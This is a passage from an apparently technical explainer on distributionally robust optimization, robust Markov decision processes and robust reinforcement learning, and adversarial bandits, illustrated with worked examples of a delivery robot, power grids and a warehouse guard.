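If demand follows a bell curve, the best order is 117 meals and the profit is 744. The robust order of 115 earns only about 0.2 less, but protection costs much more when margins are thin. At a cost of 9.70 per meal (where the formula no longer applies, since demand can't be negative), the robust kitchen cooks nothing, because demand might be zero on one day in 26 and 104 on all the others. This distribution also has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and under it each meal brings in at most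 9.62 on average. Under the bell curve, the kitchen could cook 62 meals and earn about 16 a day. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, criticize Scarf's approach because its worst case has only two possible demands, and the order that guards against it can do badly in more likely conditions. They also find it curious to assume that someone would know the mean and variance exactly and nothing else.

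### What each kind of set can reach

The protection DRO gives depends on which distributions the designer puts into *U*. We can compare the main kinds of set by the worst average loss each allows for a single decision. Suppose the delivery company has records of 100 trips. Ninety had a loss of 0, and ten were late and had a loss of 10 each for the refund, so the average loss is 1. Driving into a glass wall would cause a loss of 100, but it never happened on these trips. That is weak evidence that it can't happen, because an event with a 1 percent chance is missing from 100 independent trips 37 percent of the time.

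Scarf's kind of set contains every distribution with given moments, such as the mean and variance. The recorded losses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value at least *k* standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1/*k*². A crash is 33 standard deviations from the mean, so its probability is at most 1 in 1,089. The average loss is 1 under every distribution in the set.

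These moments can be wrong because they come from the same 100 trips. If 1 percent of all trips end in a crash, the true standard deviation is about 10, and the true distribution lies outside the set. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version by Delage and Ye that lets the mean and variance vary around their estimates, with margins wide enough to include the true distribution at any chosen level of confidence. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so even when the moments are exact, the set always includes implausible distributions that ample data could have excluded.

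**Divergences.** A φ-divergence compares two distributions outcome by outcome. If the nominal probabilities are *p̂*ⱼ and the alternative ones *p*ⱼ, it is

$$D_\phi(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_j \hat p_j\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_j}{\hat p_j}\right)$$

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. With φ(*t*) = *t* log *t*, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is another name for the relative entropy in Hansen and Sargent's rule. Finding the worst distribution within a radius *r* looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number:

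$$\max_{D(P\|\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

We can replace the hard limit *r* on divergence with a penalty of λ per unit. For a fixed λ, Hansen and Sargent's formula, with its signs changed for losses, gives the worst value of the average loss minus the penalty as λ log E[*e*^(ℓ/λ)]. Since the limit keeps the penalty to at most λ*r*, adding λ*r* gives an upper bound on the worst average loss within the limit. This holds for every λ, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst average loss.

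The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(ℓ/λ), so it makes bad outcomes more likely. At a radius of 0.1, the best λ is about 8.8. The chance of a refund rises from 0.1 to 0.257, and the average loss rises from 1 to 2.57. At any radius of 2.30 or more, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the refund, and the average loss stays at 10. The crash keeps its nominal probability of zero, as the bridge collapse does under Hansen and Sargent's rule.

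A designer who thinks of the crash can add it to the nominal model by hand. If the crash gets a probability of 1 in 1,000, taken from the trips that went well, the nominal average rises only from 1 to 1.1, but the worst average at a radius of 0.1 rises from 2.57 to about 4.9. A Kullback-Leibler set can therefore increase a small probability considerably, but only if the designer has included the outcome in the nominal model.

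**A cap on the ratio.** A designer can also cap how far any probability may grow, by requiring that *p*ⱼ ≤ *p̂*ⱼ/α. To find the worst distribution, give the largest loss as much probability as the cap allows, then the next largest, and continue until the probabilities sum to one. This yields the average over the worst share α of outcomes, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.2, it is the average over the worst 20 of the 100 trips, ten with refunds and ten without, which is 5. The dual form is

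$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\max(\ell-t,0)\big]\right\}$$

where the best *t* is the loss at which the worst share begins. The cap on a zero probability is zero, so CVaR gives the unseen crash no weight either. The link between caution about risk and caution about distributions is general. Kuhn and colleagues cite the theorem that, given a mild continuity condition, every risk measure that satisfies a standard list of axioms (a "coherent" one) equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions. A bank that limits its CVaR is therefore already doing a kind of DRO, whether it accepts Ellsberg's reasons or not.

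The **total variation** distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is the φ-divergence with φ(*t*) = |*t* − 1|/2. At a radius of 0.05, the worst distribution moves 5 percentage points of probability from the best outcomes to the worst one. If the company has listed the crash as possible, the average loss becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. If it has listed only 0 and 10, the probability moves to the refund and the average loss is 1.5. Adding a worse event to the list, with a loss of 10,000, raises the average loss to 501. Gao and Kleywegt raise the same difficulty with Burg entropy, another φ-divergence. The amount of probability that can shift to an unseen event depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the event is.

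**Wasserstein distance.** Here, the distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other, as if probability were earth that someone had to shovel from place to place. The cost is the amount of probability times the distance it travels, so the designer has to say how far apart any two outcomes are. If *d* is that distance, the dual form that Gao and Kleywegt prove in a very general setting is, for the simplest version,

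$$\max_{W(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\max_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,\hat z)\big)\Big]\right\}$$

Again λ sets a penalty, this time for transport. Each recorded outcome *ẑ* moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty for moving there is greatest. If a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most *N* + 1 points, where *N* is the number of recorded outcomes. In that distribution, each recorded outcome moves to a single point, except that one may split between two.

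If the loss never rises by more than *L* per unit of distance (*L* is its Lipschitz constant), a price of *L* makes every move pointless, and the formula gives a simple bound:

$$\max_{W(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+L\,r$$

The worst case adds a penalty of at most *L* times the radius, and exactly that much if there is room to move along the steepest slope. For a linear prediction rule judged by its absolute error, *L* is the size of the rule's weights, so guarding against shifted inputs amounts to penalizing large weights. Machine learning had long used such penalties, known as regularization, and Kuhn and colleagues treat this protection against shifted inputs as one explanation of why they work.

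If the company measures distance by the difference in loss, then *L* is 1, and a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case average loss of 1.5. The average reaches 1.5 if 0.005 of probability moves from a good trip to a crash, or if the loss of every trip rises by 0.5. The set therefore allows for a crash, but only with a chance of about half a percent. A true chance of 1 percent would put the average near 2, which is more than the set protects against.

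| Uncertainty set | Worst average loss | Highest chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 1 | 0 |
| Mean 1 and standard deviation 3 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.1 | 2.57 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 2.30 or more | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Total variation 0.05, crash listed | 6 | 0.05 |
| Total variation 0.05, crash not listed | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein 0.5, distance in loss | 1.5 | 0.0056 |

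The choice of set determines which unseen events are considered, and it can matter more than the radius. A very large Kullback-Leibler set gives the worst figure in the table but still leaves out the one event that could ruin the company. The Wasserstein result depends just as much on the choice of distance. If the company instead measures distance by how far the robot would have to stray, a clean trip past the bus shelter may be very close to a crash. If that distance is 1, a radius of 0.05 is enough to bring the average to 6, as with total variation. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different outcomes are 1 apart.

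Gao and Kleywegt use three photographs to show the benefit of accounting for the distance between outcomes: a true image, a low-contrast copy from a poor camera, and an image so dark that few details are visible. They compared how many pixels each image has at each level of grey. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the dark image is closer to the camera's copy than the true image is (2.33 against 5.05), so any set defined by that divergence around the copy that contains the true image also contains the dark one. By Wasserstein distance, the true image is closer (30.7 against 84.0). The measures disagree because Kullback-Leibler divergence depends only on ratios within each grey level and does not account for how similar two levels look.

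### Rare failures in networks

Network operators often have to plan for failures that don't appear in their data, because lines and substations seldom fail and a network with *n* parts that can fail has 2ⁿ combinations of failures. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) starts with a small network in which goods pass through three relay points, each of which may fail. The planner buys capacity in advance and pays 1,000 for each unit that doesn't arrive. Decisions based on sample averages needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5 percent of the best achievable cost. Decisions based on a Wasserstein set with a radius of only 0.001 did much better on small samples.

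A total variation set did no better than sample averages at any radius, and sometimes did worse. The only case it can add to the recorded failures is the worst one, in which every relay point fails. No amount of capacity helps in that case, so guarding against it gives the buyer no reason to prepare for one or two relay points failing.

The same team then simulated line failures on standard test models of power grids with 14, 30 and 118 nodes. Only about a tenth of the training samples contained a failure. Compared with using sample averages, the Wasserstein method reduced costs on new samples by up to about 15, 10 and 5 percent on the three grids, though the advantage shrank with more data. Classical robust optimization, which guarded against a fixed number of simultaneous failures, led to costs 5, 1 and 15 percent higher than the Wasserstein method.

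These comparisons used the best setting of each method for each grid, which an operator would not know in advance. The simulated lines also failed independently, whereas real failures often cascade. And the advantage depends on the stakes, since ignoring failures that were both rare and minor did little harm. Still, the tests show that a designer can prepare for failures missing from the records without assuming the worst about everything, at least when those failures involve lines the operator already knows about.

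### What the guarantee requires

The best-known theoretical support for Wasserstein sets is a theorem in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. Let *x̂* be the robust decision computed from *N* samples and *Ĵ* its worst-case expected loss over the set. The theorem states that, for a suitable radius, the true expected loss is no higher than *Ĵ* with a probability of at least 1 − β:

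$$\Pr\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\hat x,Z)]\le\hat J\right\}\ge1-\beta$$

Here β is a chance of error that the designer picks, such as 0.05. The proof uses a result about how quickly samples come to resemble their source. With probability 1 − β, the true distribution *P* lies within the radius, in which case no decision has a true expected loss above its worst case over the set. This bound applies to all decisions at once, including the one the optimizer picked, so it remains valid despite the optimizer's curse. The usual sets built on Kullback-Leibler divergence don't provide this guarantee for quantities that vary continuously. The empirical distribution assigns positive probability to a few exact values, each of which has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the set contains the true distribution with probability zero.

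The theorem holds only if the samples are independent draws from the same distribution that the decision will face. This excludes a city that changes its streets and a thief who watches the robot. The distribution must also have light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. Any quantity with a fixed upper and lower limit meets this condition. The required radius shrinks with more data, but slowly if *Z* has many components. Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data if *Z* has one component, and 1,024 times as much if it has ten.

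The formula for the radius also contains constants that depend on the tail of the true distribution, the part that the data show least well. Subramanyam and colleagues give an explicit radius for cases with a finite list of outcomes, which can be applied to the delivery records. If the list is 0 and 10, then 100 trips and a confidence of 95 percent give a radius of 2.5 and a bound of 3.5 on the average loss. If the list also includes the crash, the radius is 29 and the bound is 30, and even 10,000 trips would leave a radius of 3.9. Each bound is valid only if the list is complete.

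A bound of 30 is also far looser than the records justify. A hundred trips without a crash rule out a crash rate above 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and a 3 percent rate would add only about 3 to the average loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the theoretical radius over-conservative and advise tuning it on the data, for instance by cross-validation, in which the designer sets aside some of the data to test each candidate radius. The theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way. Tuning also does not help with the crash, because the trips set aside do not contain one either.

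Kuhn and colleagues' survey places this theorem in a wider framework. For all the families above, they separate the designer's choice of a decision from "nature's subproblem", the search for the worst distribution, and use duality to turn that search into a problem a computer can solve. The worst average over a well-chosen set of distributions is sometimes easier to compute than the exact average under a single known distribution, which can be extremely hard to compute when many quantities are uncertain. Their framework covers decisions where all the uncertainty resolves after a single choice. A robot crossing a city instead makes a new choice at every corner, and an error in its model can compound from one corner to the next.

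## How does an agent plan many steps ahead with a model that may be wrong?

A model that is slightly wrong about one step can be badly wrong about a long trip. Suppose the robot's model gives it a 99 percent chance of getting through each junction, while the true figure is 97 percent. Over 50 junctions, the model predicts a 61 percent chance of arriving, but the true chance is 22 percent.

If the model is right, an agent can plan such a trip with the Bellman equation, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads:

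$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right\}$$

Because *V* appears on both sides of the equation, the usual method is to start with a guess, such as zero for every state, put it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeat. This procedure is called value iteration, and each pass over all the states is called a sweep.

A robust MDP has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but an uncertainty set *U* replaces the single table of transition probabilities. Iyengar introduced the framework in 2005, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui in a separate paper that year. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

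$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in U}V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

Trying every model in the set is impractical even in small problems. If each of 20 states has two candidate sets of transition probabilities, they combine into more than a million models.

### The worst case, one step at a time

The robust Bellman equation avoids this search by looking for the worst case separately at each step. Fix a policy. Its value in a state is the reward now plus the discounted average of the values of the next states, and those values depend on the model too. If we can pick the worst transition probabilities separately for each state, a single model in the set makes all the later values as low as possible at once. The worst value now is then the reward plus the worst average of those lowest later values. The robot may come back to the same state, but its future from there looks the same as before, so the same transition probabilities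 are still the worst. Letting the agent choose the best action in every state gives

$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P_{s,a}\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P_{s,a}(s')\,V(s')\right\}$$

where *U*ₛ,ₐ contains the possible transition probabilities after action *a* in state *s*. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, some deterministic policy achieves the best worst-case value from every state simultaneously.

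Value iteration still converges, for nearly the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. If two guesses at the values differ by at most 1 in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most 1 under any one choice of transition probabilities. The lowest averages over all allowed choices therefore differ by at most 1, and so do the values of the best actions. Discounting then multiplies the difference by γ. With γ = 0.9, every sweep shrinks the distance to the correct values by at least 10 percent, and an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 sweeps.

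In each sweep, the agent has to find the worst distribution over next states for every state and action. Duality reduces this to a search over one number, as it did for single decisions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the common sets, each such calculation takes about *S* log *S* operations, where *S* is the number of states. The ordinary average takes about *S*.

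To see how the equation changes a plan, suppose the robot can earn 1 per step on a safe route or 2 per step on a shortcut. At each step on the shortcut there is a chance *p* of a wreck that ends all further reward. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of always taking the shortcut satisfies *V* = 2 + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*, so it is 2/(0.1 + 0.9*p*):

| Chance of a wreck per step | Shortcut | Safe route |
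|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.8 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 10 |

The shortcut and the safe route are equally good at *p* = 1/9, or about 0.111. As at the icy bridge, the robust agent's choice depends only on the upper end of the uncertainty set. It takes the shortcut if the set runs from 0.05 to 0.10, and the safe route if the set runs from 0.05 to 0.15. If the true chance is 0.05, the safe route is 3.8 worse than the shortcut.

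As with the canal gate, more records can change the choice. With five wrecks in 100 steps, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.113, so the robot narrowly favors the safe route. With ten in 200, the upper end falls to about 0.09, and the robot takes the shortcut.

The better first step also depends on the robot's horizon. If value iteration starts from zero, the values after *k* sweeps are the best worst-case results over *k* steps. With a worst-case chance of a wreck of 0.15, the shortcut is the better first step for horizons of up to eight steps. At nine steps, the safe route is better, with a value of 7.76 against 7.75. A robot about to finish its shift should therefore take the shortcut even when it plans for the worst case, because it has little future reward to lose. A longer horizon favors the safe route. At γ = 0.99, the break-even chance of a wreck is only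 1 in 99.

### What rectangularity assumes

The derivation assumed that we could pick the worst transition probabilities separately in every state. This assumption is called rectangularity, because if two numbers can each lie anywhere in their own interval, whatever the other is, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. A set of transition probabilities that is rectangular by state-action pair allows a separate worst case for every action in every state. If the set is rectangular only by state, the worst case is still separate for every state, but the actions available there can be linked.

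The icy river crossing shows the difference. The reward for the bridge was 10 on a dry morning and 0 on an icy one, for the tunnel 0 and 8, and for the road 4 and 1. With a set that is rectangular by state-action pair, the worst case is ice for the bridge and a dry morning for the tunnel, and the robot must plan for both at once. Both routes therefore guarantee only 0, choosing between them at random doesn't help, and the robot takes the road for a guaranteed 1. A set that is rectangular by state can require the weather to be the same for all three routes. The robot can then randomize between the bridge and the tunnel, as before, for a guaranteed average of 4.44.

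Neither version can link errors in different states, so the worst case can include every error at once. Suppose a trip has ten junctions, and the robot estimates a 98 percent chance of passing each one safely, with a worst case of 95 percent. Its estimate for the whole trip is 82 percent, and the rectangular worst case is 60 percent. But if only road works cause the extra danger, and the city has two road crews that can each affect one junction a day, the true worst case is 77 percent. A rectangular set cannot express that limit, so the robot may refuse a trip that it should make.

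If the unknown is how well the robot's new tyres grip, all ten junctions are good or bad together, so 60 percent is a real possibility and assuming rectangularity does not make the plan too cautious. It does so mainly when the errors have separate causes that seldom coincide, or when the same condition harms one option and helps another, as ice does at the river.

Without rectangularity, planning can become extremely hard. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), citing a 2013 study by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, reports that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. The best policy may also be non-stationary, meaning that the right action in a state depends on more than the state itself. If the whole city shares the same weather, for example, a robot that slid on one bridge has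 reason to avoid the next. Under a rectangular set, the robot can't use what happened on one bridge as evidence about another.

Designers who find the worst case too pessimistic can restrict the uncertainty set, as with the two road crews, or stop optimizing for the worst case. Li and colleagues do the latter because they think fixed uncertainty sets can make policies too conservative. Their method trains the policy on transition probabilities drawn at random from a Wasserstein ball around the nominal model. It also adjusts the policy's rank, a measure of its complexity, because an overly simple policy misses real structure and an overly complex one is sensitive to model errors. They report that their method achieves higher returns on simulated robots than an ordinary learner and existing robust methods.

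But drawing models at random still means adopting a prior over them. In the shortcut example, drawing the chance of a wreck uniformly between 0.05 and 0.15 gives an average of 0.10. At that rate the shortcut is worth 10.5, so the agent would take it rather than the 10 it could guarantee itself. If the true chance is 0.15, the shortcut is worth only 8.5. That risk may be worth taking for a company with many robots but not for one with a single expensive robot.

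### How much data a robust agent needs

So far, the agent has known its nominal model exactly. Suppose instead that it has to estimate the model from a simulator, drawing the same number of samples for every state and action. It wants a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, from every state, with high probability. One might expect robustness to need more data than ordinary learning, since the agent has to prepare for many models instead of one. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this depends on the set. Chen and colleagues give the current bounds, for rewards between 0 and 1 and small enough ε. Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, σ is the radius, and the table leaves out constants and logarithms:

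| Learning problem | Total samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Robust, total variation | *SA* / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) |
| Robust, chi-squared: at least | *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) × (1 + σ/(1 − γ)) |
| Robust, chi-squared: at most | *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) × (1 + max{√σ, σ}/(1 − γ)) |

At this level of precision, robust learning under total variation needs as many samples as ordinary learning when the radius σ is below 1 − γ. For larger σ, it needs fewer by a factor of σ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 it needs a fifth as many. The upper and lower bounds match over almost the whole range of radii, so no method can do much better there.

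The chi-squared divergence is the φ-divergence with φ(*t*) = (*t* − 1)², and robust learning with it is never easier than ordinary learning. At γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, robust learning takes about 11 times as many samples. For chi-squared sets, the bounds in the table match when σ is at most about (1 − γ)² or at least about 1. Between those values, they differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 3 at γ = 0.9. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still described tight bounds across broad families of sets as an open question.

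The formulas for the worst average over next states explain the contrast. For total variation and chi-squared, respectively, Chen and colleagues give

$$\max_\alpha\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\min(V,\alpha)]-\sigma(\alpha-\min V)\right\}$$

$$\max_\alpha\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\min(V,\alpha)]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}[\min(V,\alpha)]}\right\}$$

where α runs between the lowest and the highest value of any state. Suppose the next state is worth 10 if the robot survives and 0 if it is wrecked. One wreck in 100 samples, where there might have been none, raises the estimated chance of a wreck from 0 to 0.01. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst average falls from 9.0 to 8.9, exactly as much as the ordinary average does. With a chi-squared radius of 0.2, it falls from 10 to 9.46. The square root is very steep near zero, so chance variation in the sample has about five times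 the effect.

A set with a large total variation radius also makes the problem itself easier. In the worst case, up to σ of the probability moves to the worst state in the model at every step, which narrows the gap in value between good and bad states. At γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the gap is at most 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, compared with 10 in an ordinary MDP. The robot needs fewer samples partly because the far future hardly affects its plan. The set also does not limit jumps by distance, so if the model has a state in which the robot is at the bottom of the canal, the worst case includes a jump there from the restaurant door.

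These results also assume a simulator that can start from any state on request, and few enough states to sample each one many times. They show how quickly the agent can find the best policy for its set, but not whether the real city is in that set, and more samples from the simulator do not help the agent find out.

### Searching only the likely futures

Many planning problems have far too many states to evaluate every one. Monte Carlo tree search, which helped computers master chess and Go, simulates possible futures from the present state and builds them into a tree, focusing on the moves that look best so far. The ordinary method passes the average value of the next states up the tree. Dam and colleagues made the search robust by replacing that average with the worst average over a set of probabilities close to the frequencies seen in the simulations. They proved that the error at the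 root shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* simulations, the same rate as for ordinary search, but their analysis doesn't show how the error depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree.

They tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and its moves sometimes slip. The robust versions all used a radius of 0.5. The table gives success rates when the agent planned with a slip probability of 0.3:

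| Method | Actual slip 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Chi-squared | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 48% | 32% | 28% | 20% |

The chi-squared and Wasserstein versions succeed far more often than ordinary search, but protection against model error can't fully explain this. Their success rates are also more than three times as high in the middle column, where the planning model was correct. Apart from a small effect of discounting, no robust policy can beat the best ordinary policy when the model is correct, so the ordinary search evidently hadn't found that policy. The advantage also doesn't grow as conditions get worse than planned. The Wasserstein version's success rate is 3.9 times that of ordinary search at a slip probability of 0.1 and 2.9 times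 at 0.5.

Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty encourages more reliable decisions even without a mismatch. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from differences in how well each method searches. The table does show that uncertainty sets with equal radii are not equally useful. If only the slip probability changes, every test condition lies within 0.2 of the planning model in total variation, well inside the radius of 0.5, yet the total variation version barely improves on ordinary search. This may be because a set that lets half the probability move to the worst outcome leaves the agent little reason to prefer one move to another.

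An option-pricing task gives cleaner evidence. The agent decides when to exercise a financial option, and it plans as if the price has an even chance of rising at each step. When the actual chance was 0.8, the average reward of ordinary search fell from about 5 to nearly 0, while that of the robust versions stayed roughly steady. Even so, Dam and colleagues call their formulation overly conservative and plan to look for a less cautious one.

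### Robust planning with neural networks

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its possible states cannot be listed. Deep reinforcement learning handles such problems with neural networks. In soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method, an "actor" network chooses actions and a "critic" network estimates their value. A bonus for random behaviour keeps the policy from settling on one option too early.

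*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a robust version of soft actor-critic that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It puts a Kullback-Leibler set around the transition probabilities of every state and action, and the critic uses the worst average over that set. The dual formula for single decisions turns finding this average into a search over one number, λ.

The best λ differs for every state and action, and finding each one separately is slow, so Cui and colleagues train another network to predict it. Training with this network took less than 2 percent of the time needed with the exact calculation and gave policies that were about as robust. The formula also contains the logarithm of an average over possible next states, but the data usually include only one next state for each recorded situation. They therefore train a generative model on the data and draw several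 plausible next states from it.

Every agent learned from data collected in an unaltered simulator and was then tested in altered versions. When the length of a pendulum changed by 20 percent, DR-SAC's average reward was 35 percent higher than SAC's. On a lunar lander whose engine power was off by 20 percent, DR-SAC scored 240 and every other method scored below 180. With 30 percent less power, DR-SAC scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, mostly because SAC did so badly. SAC must have scored below 25 unless DR-SAC did better with the weaker engine than its earlier 240. The gain was much smaller on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the damping in its back changed by up to 50 percent, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950. Training on the lander took 16 minutes for SAC, 36 for DR-SAC and 238 for an earlier robust method.

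The theory probably doesn't explain these gains. In a deterministic simulator like the pendulum's, each action leads to exactly one next state. If the pendulum's length changes, the same action leads to a different state, which has zero probability under the original simulator. The altered simulator therefore lies outside any Kullback-Leibler set around the original, whatever the radius. The learned model assigns some probability to neighbouring states, which may be why the method still helps. The convergence proof also assumes a finite number of actions, while the experiments used continuous ones. The returns are good evidence that DR-SAC copes with moderate changes to an engine or a pendulum, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

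A set based on distance between states, like the Wasserstein sets described earlier, can include such changes. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses one to make an agent robust after training. The agent must already have a learned model of its environment and a value function. Before every action, it simulates possible plans in its model. After each simulated step, the method shifts the predicted state in the direction that lowers its value most, by no more than a chosen radius. The agent takes the first action of the plan that does best under these shifts, then plans again from the state it reaches.

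The designer can therefore choose the radius after training and avoid the instability that training against a learned opponent may cause. But long simulations with shifted states can reach states where the learned model's predictions are nonsense. The agent keeps several copies of the model, each trained on a different sample of its data, and stops a simulation early when their predictions differ too much. Without this cutoff, the method did worse than the original agent in a test on a simulated robot arm.

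Herremans and colleagues changed the mass and friction of a simulated one-legged hopper and the damping and gearing of the arm. With the shifts included in planning, performance declined less than the original agent's in every case, including when two properties changed at once. Planning without the shifts often gave no benefit, though on the arm it accounted for a significant part of the gain. On the hopper, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but 0.12 worked worse. Longer simulations also helped, up to 70 steps, after which the model's errors compounded too far.

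The method does not solve the robust MDP. With one simulated step, it carries out a single robust Bellman calculation. With more steps, it no longer does so, because the shifts lower the value that the agent learned for the unaltered world, not the worst-case value. Herremans and colleagues argue that the two values often agree, since a state from which the hopper can't avoid falling is bad under either. They set the radius and the cutoff by hand, raising the radius until ordinary performance collapsed, tightening the cutoff, and repeating until robustness stopped improving. To follow this procedure, a designer needs altered environments for testing, which include only the changes that somebody thought to make.

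## What changes when the danger comes from an adversary?

Robust planning assumes the worst transition at every step, even though nature does not select outcomes to harm the agent. An adversary can watch the agent or infer its policy, look for the situation in which that policy does worst, and return to it repeatedly. A hundred nights without a break-in at a warehouse are therefore weak evidence of safety, because a thief may have spent them watching the guard.

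### A guard and two doors

Suppose the warehouse has two doors. Each night the guard can watch one and a thief can try one, and the thief gets in if his door is unwatched. A guard who always watches the same door loses every night once the thief notices. A guard who chooses by coin flip each night loses half the time, whichever door the thief tries, even if the thief knows his method. No policy guarantees the guard better odds, because a thief who also chooses by coin flip gets in half the time against any guard who doesn't know which door he will try.

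These figures depend on who moves first and on what the other player knows by then:

| Order of moves | Guard's best policy | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Thief sees where the guard is standing, then picks a door | None helps | Every night |
| Thief knows the guard's policy but not how the coin landed | Flip a coin | Half the nights |
| Guard sees which door the thief is heading for | Go to that door | None |

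By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits to a policy first if both sides can randomize and neither sees the result of the other's coin flip. Unlike the robot at the icy river, the guard has to keep the thief from reacting to that result, for instance by flipping the coin out of sight. Alternating between the doors would also cover each half the time, but a thief who noticed the pattern would get in every night.

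A fair coin is no longer the best way to choose which door to watch if the goods behind them differ in value. Suppose the goods behind the front door are worth 3 and those behind the back are worth 1. A guard who always watches the front loses 1 a night to a thief who learns to try the back. If he instead watches the front with probability 3/4 and the back with probability 1/4, he loses an average of 0.75 a night whether the thief tries the front (3 × 1/4) or the back (1 × 3/4). Randomizing between the doors doesn't protect against a thief who enters through a skylight the guard doesn't know about.

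### Learning against an opponent

An agent that has to learn the payoffs as it goes faces an adversarial bandit problem. In each of *T* rounds, an adversary gives each of *K* options a loss between 0 and 1. The agent picks one option and sees only that option's loss. The losses can arise in any way, so the problem also suits routing and online advertising, where *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that rewards may drift over time without any opponent.

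Exp3, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 2003, keeps an estimate *L̂*ᵢ of each option's total loss so far and picks options with high estimates less often:

$$\hat L_{t,i}=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\ell_{s,i}}{p_{s,i}}\,\mathbf{1}[a_s=i],\qquad p_{t,i}=\frac{e^{-\eta\hat L_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta\hat L_{t,j}}}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the option the agent picked in round *s*, *p*ₛ,ᵢ is the probability that it would pick option *i* in that round, and η sets how fast it reacts. Dividing by the probability makes up for the losses the agent didn't see. If it tries an option a quarter of the time, each loss it observes there counts four times. Suppose the guard plans for 100 nights and uses the recommended η of 0.083. If the thief gets past him on the first night, the guard's chance of watching the same door on the second falls from 50 to 46 percent.

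Regret here means the shortfall from the best single option, kept throughout. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, contains the standard bound for an agent that knows *T* in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\ell_{t,a_t}\right]-\min_i\sum_t\ell_{t,i}\le\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$$

For two doors and 100 nights, this allows up to 16.7 more break-ins than always watching the better door would have. For 10,000 nights it allows up to 167 more, or 1.7 per hundred nights. An agent that never randomizes can't have such a guarantee, because a thief who can predict which door it will watch gets in every night, even though always watching one of the two doors would have stopped him at least half the time.

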